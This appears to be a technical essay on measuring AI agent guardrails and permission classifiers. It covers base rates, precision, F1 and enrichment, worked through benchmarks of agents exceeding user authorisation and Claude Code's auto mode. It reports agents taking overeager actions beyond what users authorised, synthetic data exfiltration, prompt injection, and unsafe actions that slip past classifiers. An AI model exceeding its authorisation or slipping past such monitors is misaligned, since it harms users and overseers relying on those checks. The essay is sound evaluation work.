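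Other ways of helping reviewers have had limited success. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other researchers tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only one improved detection of rare targets. It added short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback among the ordinary trials, but it also raised false alarms.

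CREST's *Detecting Rare Targets*, a guide from a research centre on security threats, describes a related method in which airports superimpose images of threats on the X-rays of some real bags. A guardrail team could likewise plant known unsafe commands in the review queue, without running them. The planted commands would make unsafe cases less rare for the reviewer and show how many the reviewer misses. The team would have to leave them out when it calculates precision, or the filter would get credit for commands it never flagged.

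### What precision leaves out

The main objection is that a filter can reach high precision by flagging very little. Suppose developers replace the filter in the running example with one that flags only the most blatantly unsafe commands, such as those that wipe the user's home directory. It flags ten actions, and nine are unsafe. Precision rises from 8.3% to 90%, but recall falls from 90% to 9%, so 91 unsafe actions go ahead without review. Among the unflagged actions, 0.91% are unsafe, barely less than the 1% in the unfiltered traffic.

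Axelsson's own figures show that precision is a poor measure of misses. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that misses 30% of intrusions has a precision only eight points lower than one that misses none, and a detector that misses half of them still has a precision of 50%. By contrast, a tenfold rise in the false positive rate lowers the precision of the detector that misses none by 50 points. A developer who aims only for high precision therefore has far more to gain from cutting false alarms than from catching more intrusions.

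The defence is that precision was meant to be read alongside recall, and Axelsson does read it that way. He gives each precision figure for a stated recall, and he sets numerical requirements for both recall and false alarms. He also wants the absence of an alarm to mean that there is no intrusion, but the probability of this cannot replace recall when intrusions are so rare. In his installation, that probability would be 99.998% even for a detector that never raised an alarm.

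Reporting precision and recall together makes it clear that the blatant-commands filter (90% precision, 9% recall) is not safe. The original filter (8.3% precision, 90% recall) may be the better choice or an unworkable one, depending on who reviews its flags. If the reviewer is a second classifier, low precision only adds computation, but people can stop trusting a queue that is mostly false alarms. Claude Code's original approval prompts amounted to a filter with perfect recall and precision equal to the base rate, and the approval fatigue that Anthropic reported is what we would expect from Axelsson's argument.

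## The case for reporting error rates on the full benchmark

Error rates are worth reporting because recall and the false positive rate, unlike precision, stay the same when only the share of unsafe cases changes. A developer can raise a guardrail's precision by adding more unsafe cases of the same kind to the benchmark, but this does not improve its error rates.

*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, includes an unplanned test of how the share of attacks affects a detector's scores. It compared ten detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. One test set had 11,250 attacks hidden in emails and another had 22,550 hidden in tables, but both used the same 11,248 harmless prompts. One detector, Deepset, caught nearly every attack in both sets and presumably flagged the same harmless prompts each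 time. But its precision rose from 64% to 78%, and its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.78 to 0.87. The email figures imply that Deepset flagged about 56% of the harmless prompts, which is not obvious from either precision or F1.

Recall can still change with the kind of unsafe case. Another detector in the same tests, Sentinel, caught 82% of the attacks in emails and 2% of those in tables. Pooling the two sets would give a recall of about 29%, which is far from the recall on either set. A benchmark with several kinds of unsafe case therefore needs a separate recall figure for each.

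### Converting precision to another base rate

Because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the mix of safe and unsafe cases, the odds behind a precision figure scale with the odds behind the base rate:

new precision odds = old precision odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

Suppose a guardrail has 95% precision on a benchmark where half the cases are unsafe. The base-rate odds are 1:1, and the odds that a flagged case is unsafe are 19:1. If the same classifier runs at the same threshold on traffic where one action in 1,000 is unsafe, the base-rate odds fall to 1:999 and the odds that a flagged case is unsafe fall to 19:999, a precision of about 1.9%. The guardrail then raises about 53 false alarms for every real one, compared with one false alarm for every 19 real ones on the benchmark.

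A guardrail with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate has 95% precision on a benchmark where half the cases are unsafe. Among 100,000 actions, 100 of them unsafe, the same guardrail flags 95 unsafe actions and 4,995 safe ones, so its precision is about 1.9%.

The rule also predicts the Deepset result. The tables set has about twice as many attacks per harmless prompt as the emails set, so the odds that a flagged prompt is an attack should double, from 64:36 to 128:36. This gives a precision of 78%, which matches the figure in the post.

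If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, a guardrail with 95% recall would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 20,000 to keep 95% precision. Many benchmarks have too few safe cases to show a rate that low. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 agent trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task), of which 503 are safe. If a guardrail flagged none of the 503, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, even with perfect recall, its precision would be only about 14% where one trajectory in 1,000 is unsafe. Evaluations should therefore report the number of safe cases along with the false positive rate.

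### How F1 depends on the base rate

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low. In terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × flagged unsafe cases ÷ (all flagged cases + all unsafe cases)

For the filter in the running example, F1 is 180 ÷ (1,080 + 100), or 0.15. With the same error rates, F1 would be 0.90 if half the actions were unsafe and 0.02 if one in 1,000 were.

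A guardrail that flags everything has perfect recall and a precision equal to the base rate p, so its F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p). If half the cases in a benchmark are unsafe, that F1 is 0.67. *HINTBench*, by Wang, Hou and colleagues, studies agents that go wrong without any attack, and 523 of the 629 trajectories in its first release are risky. Flagging all 629 gives 83% precision and an F1 of about 0.91.

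Something similar happened on an earlier release of ATBench, described in the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG* (2026), which had 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories. The published figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, imply that it flagged 498 of the 500 trajectories, including every safe one. Its F1 was 0.66, higher than seven of the nine existing guard models in the comparison. One of those seven, Llama Guard 3, flagged 17 unsafe trajectories and no safe ones, for an F1 of 0.13. Llama Guard 3 misses far too much to rely on, but its flags do suggest that a trajectory is unsafe, whereas flags from Llama 3.1 8B are essentially uninformative because it flagged nearly everything.

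The base rate can also change which of two serious candidates comes out ahead. On the larger ATBench, GPT-5.4 has the highest F1, 0.767, and Gemini 3 Flash scores 0.749. Since Li and colleagues give precision, recall and the unsafe share, we can recover the false positive rates:

false positive rate = recall × base-rate odds ÷ precision odds

GPT-5.4 caught more of the unsafe trajectories than Gemini 3 Flash (87% against 71%), but it also flagged more of the safe ones (about 40% against about 18%). If those rates held as the unsafe share changed, GPT-5.4 would have the higher F1 when more than about 43% of trajectories were unsafe, and Gemini 3 Flash would have the higher F1 below that. On a set where 1% were unsafe, GPT-5.4 would have an F1 of 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.07. A developer who picks a model by its F1 on a balanced benchmark accepts that benchmark's balance between misses and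 false alarms, perhaps without noticing.

Averaging the F1 for unsafe cases with the F1 for safe ones lowers the score for flagging everything. On HINTBench's first release, flagging everything would score 0.45 on this average, compared with 0.91 on the F1 for unsafe cases alone, because its F1 for safe cases is zero. The average still depends on the share of unsafe cases. For the running filter, it is 0.90 when half the actions are unsafe and 0.55 when 1% are.

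### The unsafe share of published benchmarks

Benchmark builders choose the unsafe share and usually want enough unsafe cases to study. Li and colleagues state that ATBench tests evaluators and guard models but does not measure how often deployed agents behave unsafely.

The share can also depend on where a user draws the line. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, grade actions on real websites as SAFE, LOW risk or HIGH risk. Adding an item to a shopping cart is LOW, and posting a public review is HIGH. They let users decide whether a guardrail should stop the agent at LOW or only at HIGH. About 68% of the actions count as unsafe under the stricter setting and 22% under the looser one. (Their three counts sum to 4,956, although they give the total as 4,939.)

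Readers also need to check how a measure is defined. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, introduce Pre-Exec Bench, a set of plans that an agent has drawn up but not yet carried out. They compute "harmful detection precision" only over the harmful plans, which makes it recall. GPT-5 scored 0.990, so a reader who took the name literally would expect one flag in a hundred to be wrong. But GPT-5's overall accuracy was 42.5%, and the two figures together imply that it flagged about 95% of the harmless plans and that about 59% of its flags were wrong. Huang and colleagues do point out that GPT-5 flags too much.

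Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, leads with F1 averaged over three sets of prompts. About 7% of the prompts are unsafe in one set, ToxicChat, and 44% in another, XSTest. A guardrail with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate on both would have an F1 of 0.56 on ToxicChat and 0.89 on XSTest. The average therefore depends on the unsafe share of each dataset as well as on how well the guardrail performs. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and specificity (the share of safe content allowed, or one minus the false positive rate), and explains that F1 does not show where the errors come from.

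| Benchmark | Source | Unsafe cases | Unsafe share | F1 from flagging everything | Headline measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINTBench, first release | Wang and colleagues | 523 of 629 | 83% | 0.91 | F1 |
| WebGuard, LOW and HIGH | Zheng and colleagues | 3,392 of 4,956 | 68% | 0.81 | Accuracy over three grades |
| WebGuard, HIGH only | Zheng and colleagues | 1,108 of 4,956 | 22% | 0.37 | Recall on HIGH |
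| ATBench, first release | *AgentDoG* | 250 of 500 | 50% | 0.67 | Accuracy |
| ATBench, enlarged | Li and colleagues | 497 of 1,000 | 50% | 0.66 | F1 |
| Pre-Exec Bench | Huang and colleagues | 671 of 1,672 | 40% | 0.57 | Accuracy, and recall under another name |
| XSTest | Artificial Analysis | 200 of 450 | 44% | 0.62 | Average F1, then recall and specificity |
| ToxicChat | Artificial Analysis | not stated as a count | about 7% | 0.13 | Average F1, then recall and specificity |

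The filter in the running example, with its likelihood ratio of 9, would have a precision of about 98% on HINTBench's mix of safe and unsafe cases and 40% on ToxicChat's. None of the headline measures in the table is a false positive rate, but readers can calculate it from the specificity that Artificial Analysis reports and often from the other papers' figures.

### Which safe cases to count

The false positive rate depends on which safe cases a benchmark contains. In an invented example, a guardrail's classifier reviews 1,000 safe commands and wrongly blocks 30 of them, a false positive rate of 3%. In the same sessions, the agent also made 4,000 harmless file reads, which never go to the classifier. If the developer counts those reads as safe cases that the system correctly allowed, the rate becomes 30 ÷ 5,000, or 0.6%. Counting enough file reads could bring the rate arbitrarily close to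 zero.

Claude Code's permission rules let file reads through in this way, so the choice of denominator matters in practice. The 3% figure is the relevant one for someone assessing the classifier, while a user who wants to know how often the agent will have a harmless step blocked needs the 0.6% figure.

The file reads affect the base rate too. Suppose the sessions also contain 10 unsafe commands and the guardrail blocks 9 of them. The base-rate odds are 10:1,000 among commands and 10:5,000 among all actions. Including the reads divides the base-rate odds by five and multiplies the likelihood ratio by five, so precision is 9 ÷ 39, or 23%, either way. Combining a false positive rate from one population with a base rate from the other gives the wrong precision. For example, the 0.6% false positive rate among all actions and the 10:1,000 odds among commands give 60%. One advantage of calculating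 precision directly from the blocked commands is that it avoids this mistake.

Benchmarks differ in how hard their safe cases are. The 250 safe prompts in XSTest contain words that people associate with dangerous requests. Li and colleagues build safe and unsafe trajectories in pairs from the same scenario. In the safe version, the risk is absent or the agent handles it correctly, so a guardrail can't pass these cases just by recognising a suspicious setting.

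Other benchmarks contain easier harmless cases. For WebGuard, annotators recorded every action on a page that would change something, and the remaining actions received the SAFE label by default. These could include plain navigation links, which few guardrails should flag. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* took its harmless cases from a separate dataset of prompts and placed its attacks inside emails and tables. A detector could partly distinguish the two by format, and the results don't show how often it would flag an ordinary email.

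The remedy is to publish the denominator and report hard and ordinary safe cases separately. Pooling them can hide a high error rate on the hard cases when ordinary cases are far more numerous. For example, the prompts that Artificial Analysis used included about 4,700 safe prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users of a chatbot demo, and 250 difficult safe prompts from XSTest. If a hypothetical guardrail flagged 2% of the first group and 20% of the second, its pooled false positive rate would be only 2.9%. Artificial Analysis gives each dataset equal weight, which would produce 11% for these two, but its chart of recall against specificity also lets readers look at one dataset at a time.

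With separate rates, a developer can estimate the false positive rate for a particular product. The invented guardrail will flag about 2.2% of safe cases if 1% of the safe traffic is difficult, and about 5.6% if 20% is difficult. A crisis help line, where harmless messages often mention violence or suicide, would be closer to the second figure than a recipe assistant would.

### Reporting precision on a filtered subset

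Precision on a filtered subset is a valid way to answer questions about that subset, such as how much of a reviewer's queue will be worth reading, or which of two second-stage classifiers raises fewer false alarms on the same queue at the same recall. But it is misleading when a developer presents it as the guardrail's score on the whole benchmark.

In the two-stage version of the running example, the second stage blocks 180 actions, 81 of them unsafe, so its precision is 45%. Guardrails of very different quality could have the same precision. A useful report would also state that the first stage used a fixed score threshold to select 1,080 of 10,000 actions, of which 90 (8.3%) were unsafe. It would then give the results for all 10,000 actions. The full system blocked 81 of the 100 unsafe actions (81% recall) and 99 of the 9,900 safe ones (a 1% false positive rate).

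Readers need the size of the subset to judge how much chance could have affected the result, and the selection rule to judge whether their own filter would send similar cases to review. They also need the subset's unsafe share as a baseline, because a reviewer that reaches 45% has done something useful if the share started at 8.3%, but nothing if it was already 45%.

The full-set figures matter most when readers compare systems. Imagine a rival guardrail that reviews all 10,000 actions and blocks 81 unsafe actions and 99 safe ones, the same numbers as the two-stage system. The rival has a recall of 81% and a false positive rate of 1%, while the second stage has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% on the 1,080 actions it receives. A reader who compares these rates will wrongly conclude that the two-stage system catches more unsafe actions and raises ten times as many false alarms.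 The rates differ because the second stage's figures leave out the 10 unsafe and 8,910 safe actions that the first stage let through.

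## The case for reporting enrichment over the base rate

A guardrail's precision is hard to interpret without knowing what share of a random selection would be unsafe. If 1% of actions are unsafe and half of the guardrail's flags are correct, its flags are correct 50 times as often as random flags would be. The same precision on a benchmark where half the actions are unsafe is no better than chance. The enrichment factor, which is precision divided by the base rate, is 50 in the first case and 1 in the second.

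Brocidiacono and colleagues call the enrichment factor easy to interpret because it gives a model's success rate relative to random selection. In their results, the docking program Vina had a median enrichment of 7.7 on the DUD-E benchmark when it selected the top 1% of compounds. On the two halves of a new benchmark, with more typical binders and a less artificial comparison set, its medians were 1.5 and 1.3, with confidence intervals that included 1. Without knowing either benchmark's mix of compounds, a reader can see that Vina lost most of its advantage over chance on the new one.

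Content moderation is an example closer to guardrails. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose user traffic for people to label. About 40% of the samples picked with a classifier's help were undesired, compared with 3.4% of random samples, an enrichment of about 12. Without the random samples, nobody could tell whether the 40% came from good selection or from unusually bad traffic.

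For some rare categories, the enrichment was as high as 22-fold. Hateful threats made up only 0.017% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, so a 22-fold enrichment would raise their share to less than 0.4%. Although that precision is very low, reviewers would read about 270 prompts for each threat they found, rather than about 5,900.

### AmPermBench and its labels

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) is an independent stress test of Claude Code's auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four routine tasks in software operations: cancelling computing jobs, deleting old code branches, clearing out stored files (artifacts) and restarting services. The user's general intent is always clear, but the prompts are deliberately ambiguous about which objects the agent may change or how far it may go.

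Each family has 32 prompts, one for every combination of four levels of specificity, four levels of blast radius (how much the operation could affect) and two levels of risk. An answer key lists what the agent may change and what it must leave alone. In one prompt, for example, the agent may cancel a single job and must preserve four others. An action is "unsafe" here if it exceeds what the user authorised, even when the command is ordinary.

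The agent ran once on each prompt and took 253 actions that changed something. A language model, Claude Opus, judged each action against the answer key. Human annotators independently labelled a stratified sample of 50 and agreed with the model at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Six of the 50 labels were in dispute. Ji and colleagues report that reversing all six would change the overall false negative rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%, but if the same dispute rate held across all 253 actions, about 30 labels would be in dispute.

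### The pooled result

The published counts give the following table. "Allowed" includes actions that auto mode's rules let through without sending them to the classifier.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe** | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| **Safe** | 22 | 89 | 111 |
| **Total** | 49 | 204 | 253 |

Of all 253 actions, 142 were unsafe, a base rate of 56.1%. Of the 49 blocked actions, 27 were unsafe, a precision of 55.1%. The enrichment factor is 55.1 ÷ 56.1, or 0.98. A random selection of 49 actions would have contained 27.5 unsafe ones on average, so the blocks did no better than chance.

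With only 49 blocks, the 95% Wilson interval for precision runs from 41% to 68%, which puts the enrichment factor between 0.74 and 1.21 if we treat the base rate as exact and the actions as independent. The six disputed labels add uncertainty. If all six belonged to blocked actions and changed in the same direction, the factor could be as low as 0.80 or as high as 1.15. These disputes could change the enrichment factor more than the false negative rate because the factor depends on so few blocked actions.

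Auto mode selects actions twice, first when its rules decide what the classifier will review and again when the classifier decides what to block. The classifier received 160 actions, of which 91 (56.9%) were unsafe. Of the 93 actions that skipped it, 51 (54.8%) were unsafe. Routing enriched the set the classifier reviewed by a factor of only 1.01. Of the actions the classifier blocked, 55.1% were unsafe, so its own enrichment factor was 55.1 ÷ 56.9, or 0.97. Multiplying the two factors gives the overall enrichment of 0.98.

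AmPermBench probably understates the value of routing in ordinary use. It counts only actions that change something, so it doesn't measure the benefit of auto mode keeping harmless file reads and searches away from the classifier.

The prompts are also much harder than ordinary work. Ji and colleagues found far higher error rates than Anthropic had published for auto mode, but they attribute the difference to "a fundamentally different workload" rather than a contradiction. They warn against applying their results to production traffic. They tested one agent model, Sonnet 4.6, on synthetic tasks with stand-ins for the real command-line tools, and the classifier may have changed since April.

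### Four task families

The pooled factor of 0.98 combines four quite different results.

| Task family | Actions | Unsafe | Blocked | Blocked and unsafe | Base rate | Precision | Enrichment factor | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job cancellation | 89 | 32 | 21 | 15 | 36.0% | 71.4% | 1.99 | 4.5 |
| Branch cleanup | 32 | 22 | 7 | 5 | 68.8% | 71.4% | 1.04 | 1.1 |
| Artifact cleanup | 88 | 84 | 7 | 6 | 95.5% | 85.7% | 0.90 | 0.29 |
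| Service restart | 44 | 4 | 14 | 1 | 9.1% | 7.1% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| All | 253 | 142 | 49 | 27 | 56.1% | 55.1% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Job cancellation and branch cleanup have the same precision, 71.4%. In job cancellation, this is about twice the precision of random blocking, because only 36% of the actions were unsafe. In branch cleanup, more than two-thirds of the actions were unsafe, so seven random blocks would have caught 4.8 unsafe actions on average. Auto mode's seven blocks caught five.

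Auto mode did about as well as chance on both artifact cleanup and service restart, even though its precision was the highest of the four families on the first (85.7%) and the lowest on the second (7.1%). In artifact cleanup, 84 of the 88 actions were unsafe, so seven random blocks would have caught 6.7 unsafe actions on average, and auto mode's seven blocks caught six. In service restart, only four of the 44 actions were unsafe, which largely explains the low precision. Fourteen random blocks would have caught 1.3 of them on average, and auto mode's fourteen caught one.

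Pooling the families hides the good result in job cancellation because auto mode's blocks were spread unevenly across them. It blocked 32% of the service restarts, where unsafe actions were rare, but only 8% of the artifact cleanups, where nearly everything was unsafe. If the same number of actions in each family had been blocked at random, we would expect 20.3 of the 49 blocked actions to be unsafe. Auto mode blocked 27 unsafe actions, 1.33 times as many, and job cancellation accounts for more than all of the difference (15 blocked against 7.6 expected).

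The right figure depends on the question. The pooled factor describes how well the blocks picked out unsafe actions in this mix of tasks, and on that measure the uneven spread counts against auto mode. The job-cancellation row is more relevant to a team that uses the agent only to manage computing jobs.

Ji and colleagues report that auto mode's false positive rate rose from 9.2% on the lower-risk prompts to 34.8% on the higher-risk ones. They say that auto mode blocks more aggressively when the stakes are higher. Its false negative rate on the higher-risk prompts was 74.7%, so its recall was 25.3% and its likelihood ratio was 25.3 ÷ 34.8, or 0.73. It therefore blocked a smaller share of the unsafe actions than of the safe ones. Part of this may come from the service restarts, where many of the false alarms involved legitimate restarts in production.

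### Small counts and clustered actions

In three of the four families, one different decision could move the factor across 1. If all seven blocked artifact cleanups had been unsafe, the factor would have been 1.05 instead of 0.90. If two of the fourteen blocked service restarts had been unsafe, it would have been 1.57 instead of 0.79. For the seven blocked branch cleanups, it would have been 0.83 with four unsafe actions and 1.25 with six. None of these three families provides good evidence that auto mode does better or worse than chance.

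The estimate for job cancellation is more certain. The Wilson interval for 15 out of 21 is 50% to 86%, which corresponds to an enrichment factor between 1.4 and 2.4.

Even that interval assumes 21 independent decisions, but the actions are clustered by prompt. The 128 prompts produced 253 actions, about two each, and actions from the same prompt share a target, wording and often a mistake. In the service-restart tasks, the agent retried blocked commands individually, which Ji and colleagues say inflated the number of both actions and false positives. The 13 false positives in those tasks therefore represent fewer than 13 separate misjudgements.

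Ji and colleagues account for clustering with a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts instead of single actions. It gives a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4% for the overall false negative rate of 81.0%. An enrichment factor needs the same bootstrap, with precision and the base rate recomputed together in each resample, because a prompt that produces several unsafe actions affects both.

### The same errors over different denominators

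Auto mode blocked 22 safe actions. Its false positive rate is 19.8% of all 111 safe actions, or 31.9% of the 69 that the classifier received. The 31.9% rate is the one to compare with other classifiers' rates, because this classifier never received the other 42 safe actions.

The paper's text also uses the wrong denominator for one false positive rate. It reports 29.5% for service restarts, which is 13 false alarms divided by all 44 actions, including the four unsafe ones. Dividing by the 40 safe actions gives 32.5%. The paper's 10.5% for job cancellation is correct, with 6 false alarms out of 57 safe actions.

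The enrichment factor is almost the same over all actions (0.98) as over those the classifier received (0.97), but only because the actions that skipped the classifier were about as likely to be unsafe as those that reached it. So this similarity doesn't count in the metric's favour. Including a few thousand harmless file reads would have pushed the overall factor far above 1, even if the classifier had blocked the same actions.

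### Objections and the likelihood ratio

In the artifact-cleanup family, 95% of actions are unsafe, so the enrichment factor cannot exceed 1.05, and a flawless classifier would score only 0.05 higher than a random one. Benchmarks of ambiguous instructions are prone to a low ceiling like this because agents go wrong on them so often. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a later benchmark with 69 task families, scored by a fixed program instead of a model judge. Agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The benchmark doesn't test a guardrail, but one that blocked runs at those base rates could have an enrichment factor of at most about 1.5 to 1.8.

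*Novel High Affinity Sigma-1 Receptor Ligands from Minimal Ensemble Docking-Based Virtual Screening*, a drug-screening paper, calls the enrichment factor unsuitable for comparing studies that use different databases. The same caution applies to comparisons between AmPermBench's families, since job cancellation's factor of 1.99 is out of a possible 2.78.

Unlike the enrichment factor, the likelihood ratio has no ceiling set by the base rate. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 102 dangerous tasks with a safe twin. In the dangerous task, an innocent-looking command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. The twin has the same request and command but a harmless tool. Half the tasks are dangerous, so no guardrail can have an enrichment factor above 2.

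One existing guardrail, TS-Guard, judges the request, the proposed command and the interaction history. It blocked the command in 8.8% of both the dangerous tasks and their safe twins, so its enrichment factor and likelihood ratio are both 1. Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues propose, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a model a report of what changed. It blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and 1.0% of the safe ones, which gives an enrichment factor of 1.98 and a likelihood ratio of 86.

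Suppose another guardrail also caught 84.3% of the dangerous commands but blocked 10% of the safe ones. Its enrichment factor on the balanced set would be 1.79, not far below Caper's 1.98, although its likelihood ratio would be only 8.4. If both guardrails kept these error rates where 1% of commands were dangerous, about 46% of Caper's blocks would be correct, compared with about 8% of the other guardrail's. The enrichment factors on the balanced set barely reflect that difference.

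Without the report of effects, the approver model in Caper was much less selective and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Even if it had also blocked every dangerous command, its enrichment factor would have been only 1.24 and its likelihood ratio 1.6. The benchmark favours Caper to some extent, since its makers designed the twins so that the command alone gives no clue. They also tested auto mode and say it blocked few commands in either group. However, they used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result doesn't describe the product as Anthropic ships it.

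The likelihood ratio is reliable only when there are enough safe cases. Caper's ratio of 86 depends on a single false alarm among 102 twins, and a second would have halved it. The 95% interval for that false positive rate is roughly 0.2% to 5.3%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 16 to nearly 500, even if we treat the recall as exact. On AmPermBench, the artifact cleanup family has only four safe actions, one of which auto mode blocked, so its likelihood ratio of 0.29 is weak evidence that auto mode blocks safe actions in that family at a higher rate than unsafe ones.

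Neither the enrichment factor nor the likelihood ratio shows how many unsafe actions went ahead. In job cancellation, by far the best of the four families on both measures, auto mode still allowed 17 of the 32 unsafe actions.

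## Which base rate to assume for live traffic

AmPermBench has a base rate of 56% because its prompts are deliberately ambiguous. We wouldn't expect more than half of an agent's ordinary actions to exceed what the user authorised. To predict how often auto mode's blocks are right in daily use, we need its error rates and the base rate of live traffic. Anthropic published error rates when it described auto mode in March 2026, but not the base rate or precision.

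### Auto mode's published error rates

Anthropic tested the Sonnet 4.6 version of the classifier on three sets of cases. The first, used to measure the false positive rate, was 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' use of Claude Code. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts, many of them obfuscated, to send private data to an outside destination (data exfiltration).

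| | False positive rate, real traffic (10,000) | False negative rate, real overeager actions (52) | False negative rate, synthetic exfiltration (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage 2 removes most of stage 1's false alarms, but it also lets through some unsafe actions that stage 1 caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. Recall therefore probably depends on how vaguely people phrase their requests.

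Anthropic says that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. It is a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off permission checks, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully.

### The same pipeline at four base rates

The overeager set's error rates give a likelihood ratio of 11 (93.4 ÷ 8.5) for stage 1 alone and about 208 (83 ÷ 0.4) for both stages together. The next table applies these error rates to 100,000 actions at four assumed base rates.

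| Base rate | Unsafe actions | Stage 1 flags: unsafe / safe | Unsafe share after stage 1 | Final blocks: unsafe / safe | Precision of the blocks | Unsafe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 / 8,499 | 0.11% | 8 / 400 | 2% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 93 / 8,492 | 1.1% | 83 / 400 | 17% | 17 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 934 / 8,415 | 10% | 830 / 396 | 68% | 170 |
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 46,700 / 4,250 | 92% | 41,500 / 200 | 99.5% | 8,500 |

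Across the first three rows, the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all the actions are safe, but the number of correct blocks rises a hundredfold. Precision reaches 50% when about one action in 208 is unsafe.

On a benchmark where half the actions are unsafe, 99.5% of auto mode's blocks would be correct, but a user whose agent takes one unsafe action in 10,000 would see about 48 wrong blocks for every correct one. Because precision depends so heavily on the base rate, anyone who quotes a precision for auto mode should also state the base rate they assumed. If they don't have a good estimate of that rate, it is more honest to report several rows of the table than to pick one.

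Even 2% precision may be tolerable here. According to Anthropic, a false alarm leads to only a single retry, because a blocked agent can try another route. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, stopping eight unsafe actions would mean about 400 retries. Those retries would be worthwhile if one of the eight actions would have deleted a production database, but not if all eight were easy to undo.

### How far to trust the error rates

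The recall figure depends on 52 cases. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to 9 misses, and the 95% Wilson interval for 9 out of 52 is 9% to 30%. The stage 1 figure of 6.6% corresponds to 3.4 cases, which isn't a whole number. It may be an average over repeated runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

Uncertainty about the miss rate has little effect on precision. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a miss rate of 9% gives a precision of 18%, and a miss rate of 30% gives 15%. The uncertainty has a much larger effect on how many unsafe actions go ahead, which would be between 9 and 30 of every 100 unsafe actions.

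The interval for the synthetic exfiltration attempts is far narrower, about 4% to 7%, because there are 1,000 of them. But that extra certainty applies only to attempts like the ones Anthropic generated.

Precision falls almost in proportion as the false positive rate rises, and that rate is less certain than a sample of 10,000 suggests, because 0.4% means only about 40 blocks. Chance alone would allow a true rate between roughly 0.3% and 0.5%, which at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 puts precision between about 13% and 22%.

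Labelling is a bigger worry, because Anthropic doesn't say how it established that the real tool calls were safe. People may have checked every blocked call and removed the dangerous ones before calculating the rate, or Anthropic may have treated all 10,000 calls as safe because dangerous ones are rare. In the second case, some of the 40 "false alarms" could be correct blocks. If one call in 1,000 was unsafe, the sample contained about ten unsafe calls and the pipeline would have blocked eight of them, leaving 32 real false alarms and a false positive rate of 0.32%.

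The second possibility also limits how many unsafe calls the sample could contain. At 83% recall, 40 blocks means at most 48 unsafe calls, or about 1 in 208. A base rate of 1 in 100 would be impossible for this traffic, because the pipeline would have blocked 83 unsafe calls, more than the 40 calls it blocked in total. At the limit of 1 in 208, all 40 blocks would be correct and the true false positive rate would be zero. So if nobody checked the labels, the published 0.4% is compatible with any precision from 0% to 100%.

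The safe and unsafe cases also come from different sources. The safe ones are ordinary tool calls, while Anthropic picked the overeager ones from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes unsafe actions that nobody noticed. If those actions are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true recall is lower than 83%.

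People miss many dangerous commands. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, reported by Anthropic in August 2026, the research vendor replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so employees may well be more careful with real code. Still, a set that depends partly on people's refusals is likely to over-represent conspicuous cases.

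### Blocks per action and blocks per session

Published reports of guardrails in use often count sessions. In its August announcement, Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a classifier denial. It presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks".

False alarms alone could produce that figure. If each safe action has a 0.4% chance of a wrong block, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a session of n reviewed actions is:

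1 − 0.996ⁿ

The share of sessions affected by false alarms reaches 10% at about 26 reviewed actions per session. Anthropic doesn't give the length of Gusto's sessions, which strongly affects the result. With five reviewed actions per session, false alarms would affect only 2% of sessions, so most of the denials would need another explanation. With 100, they would affect 33%, and we would have to explain why Gusto saw so few.

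But real blocks tend to cluster. If false alarms always came in pairs, sessions would need about 53 reviewed actions, not 26, to reach 10%. Gusto's sessions are also more recent than the published error rates, and its engineers may do different work from Anthropic's employees.

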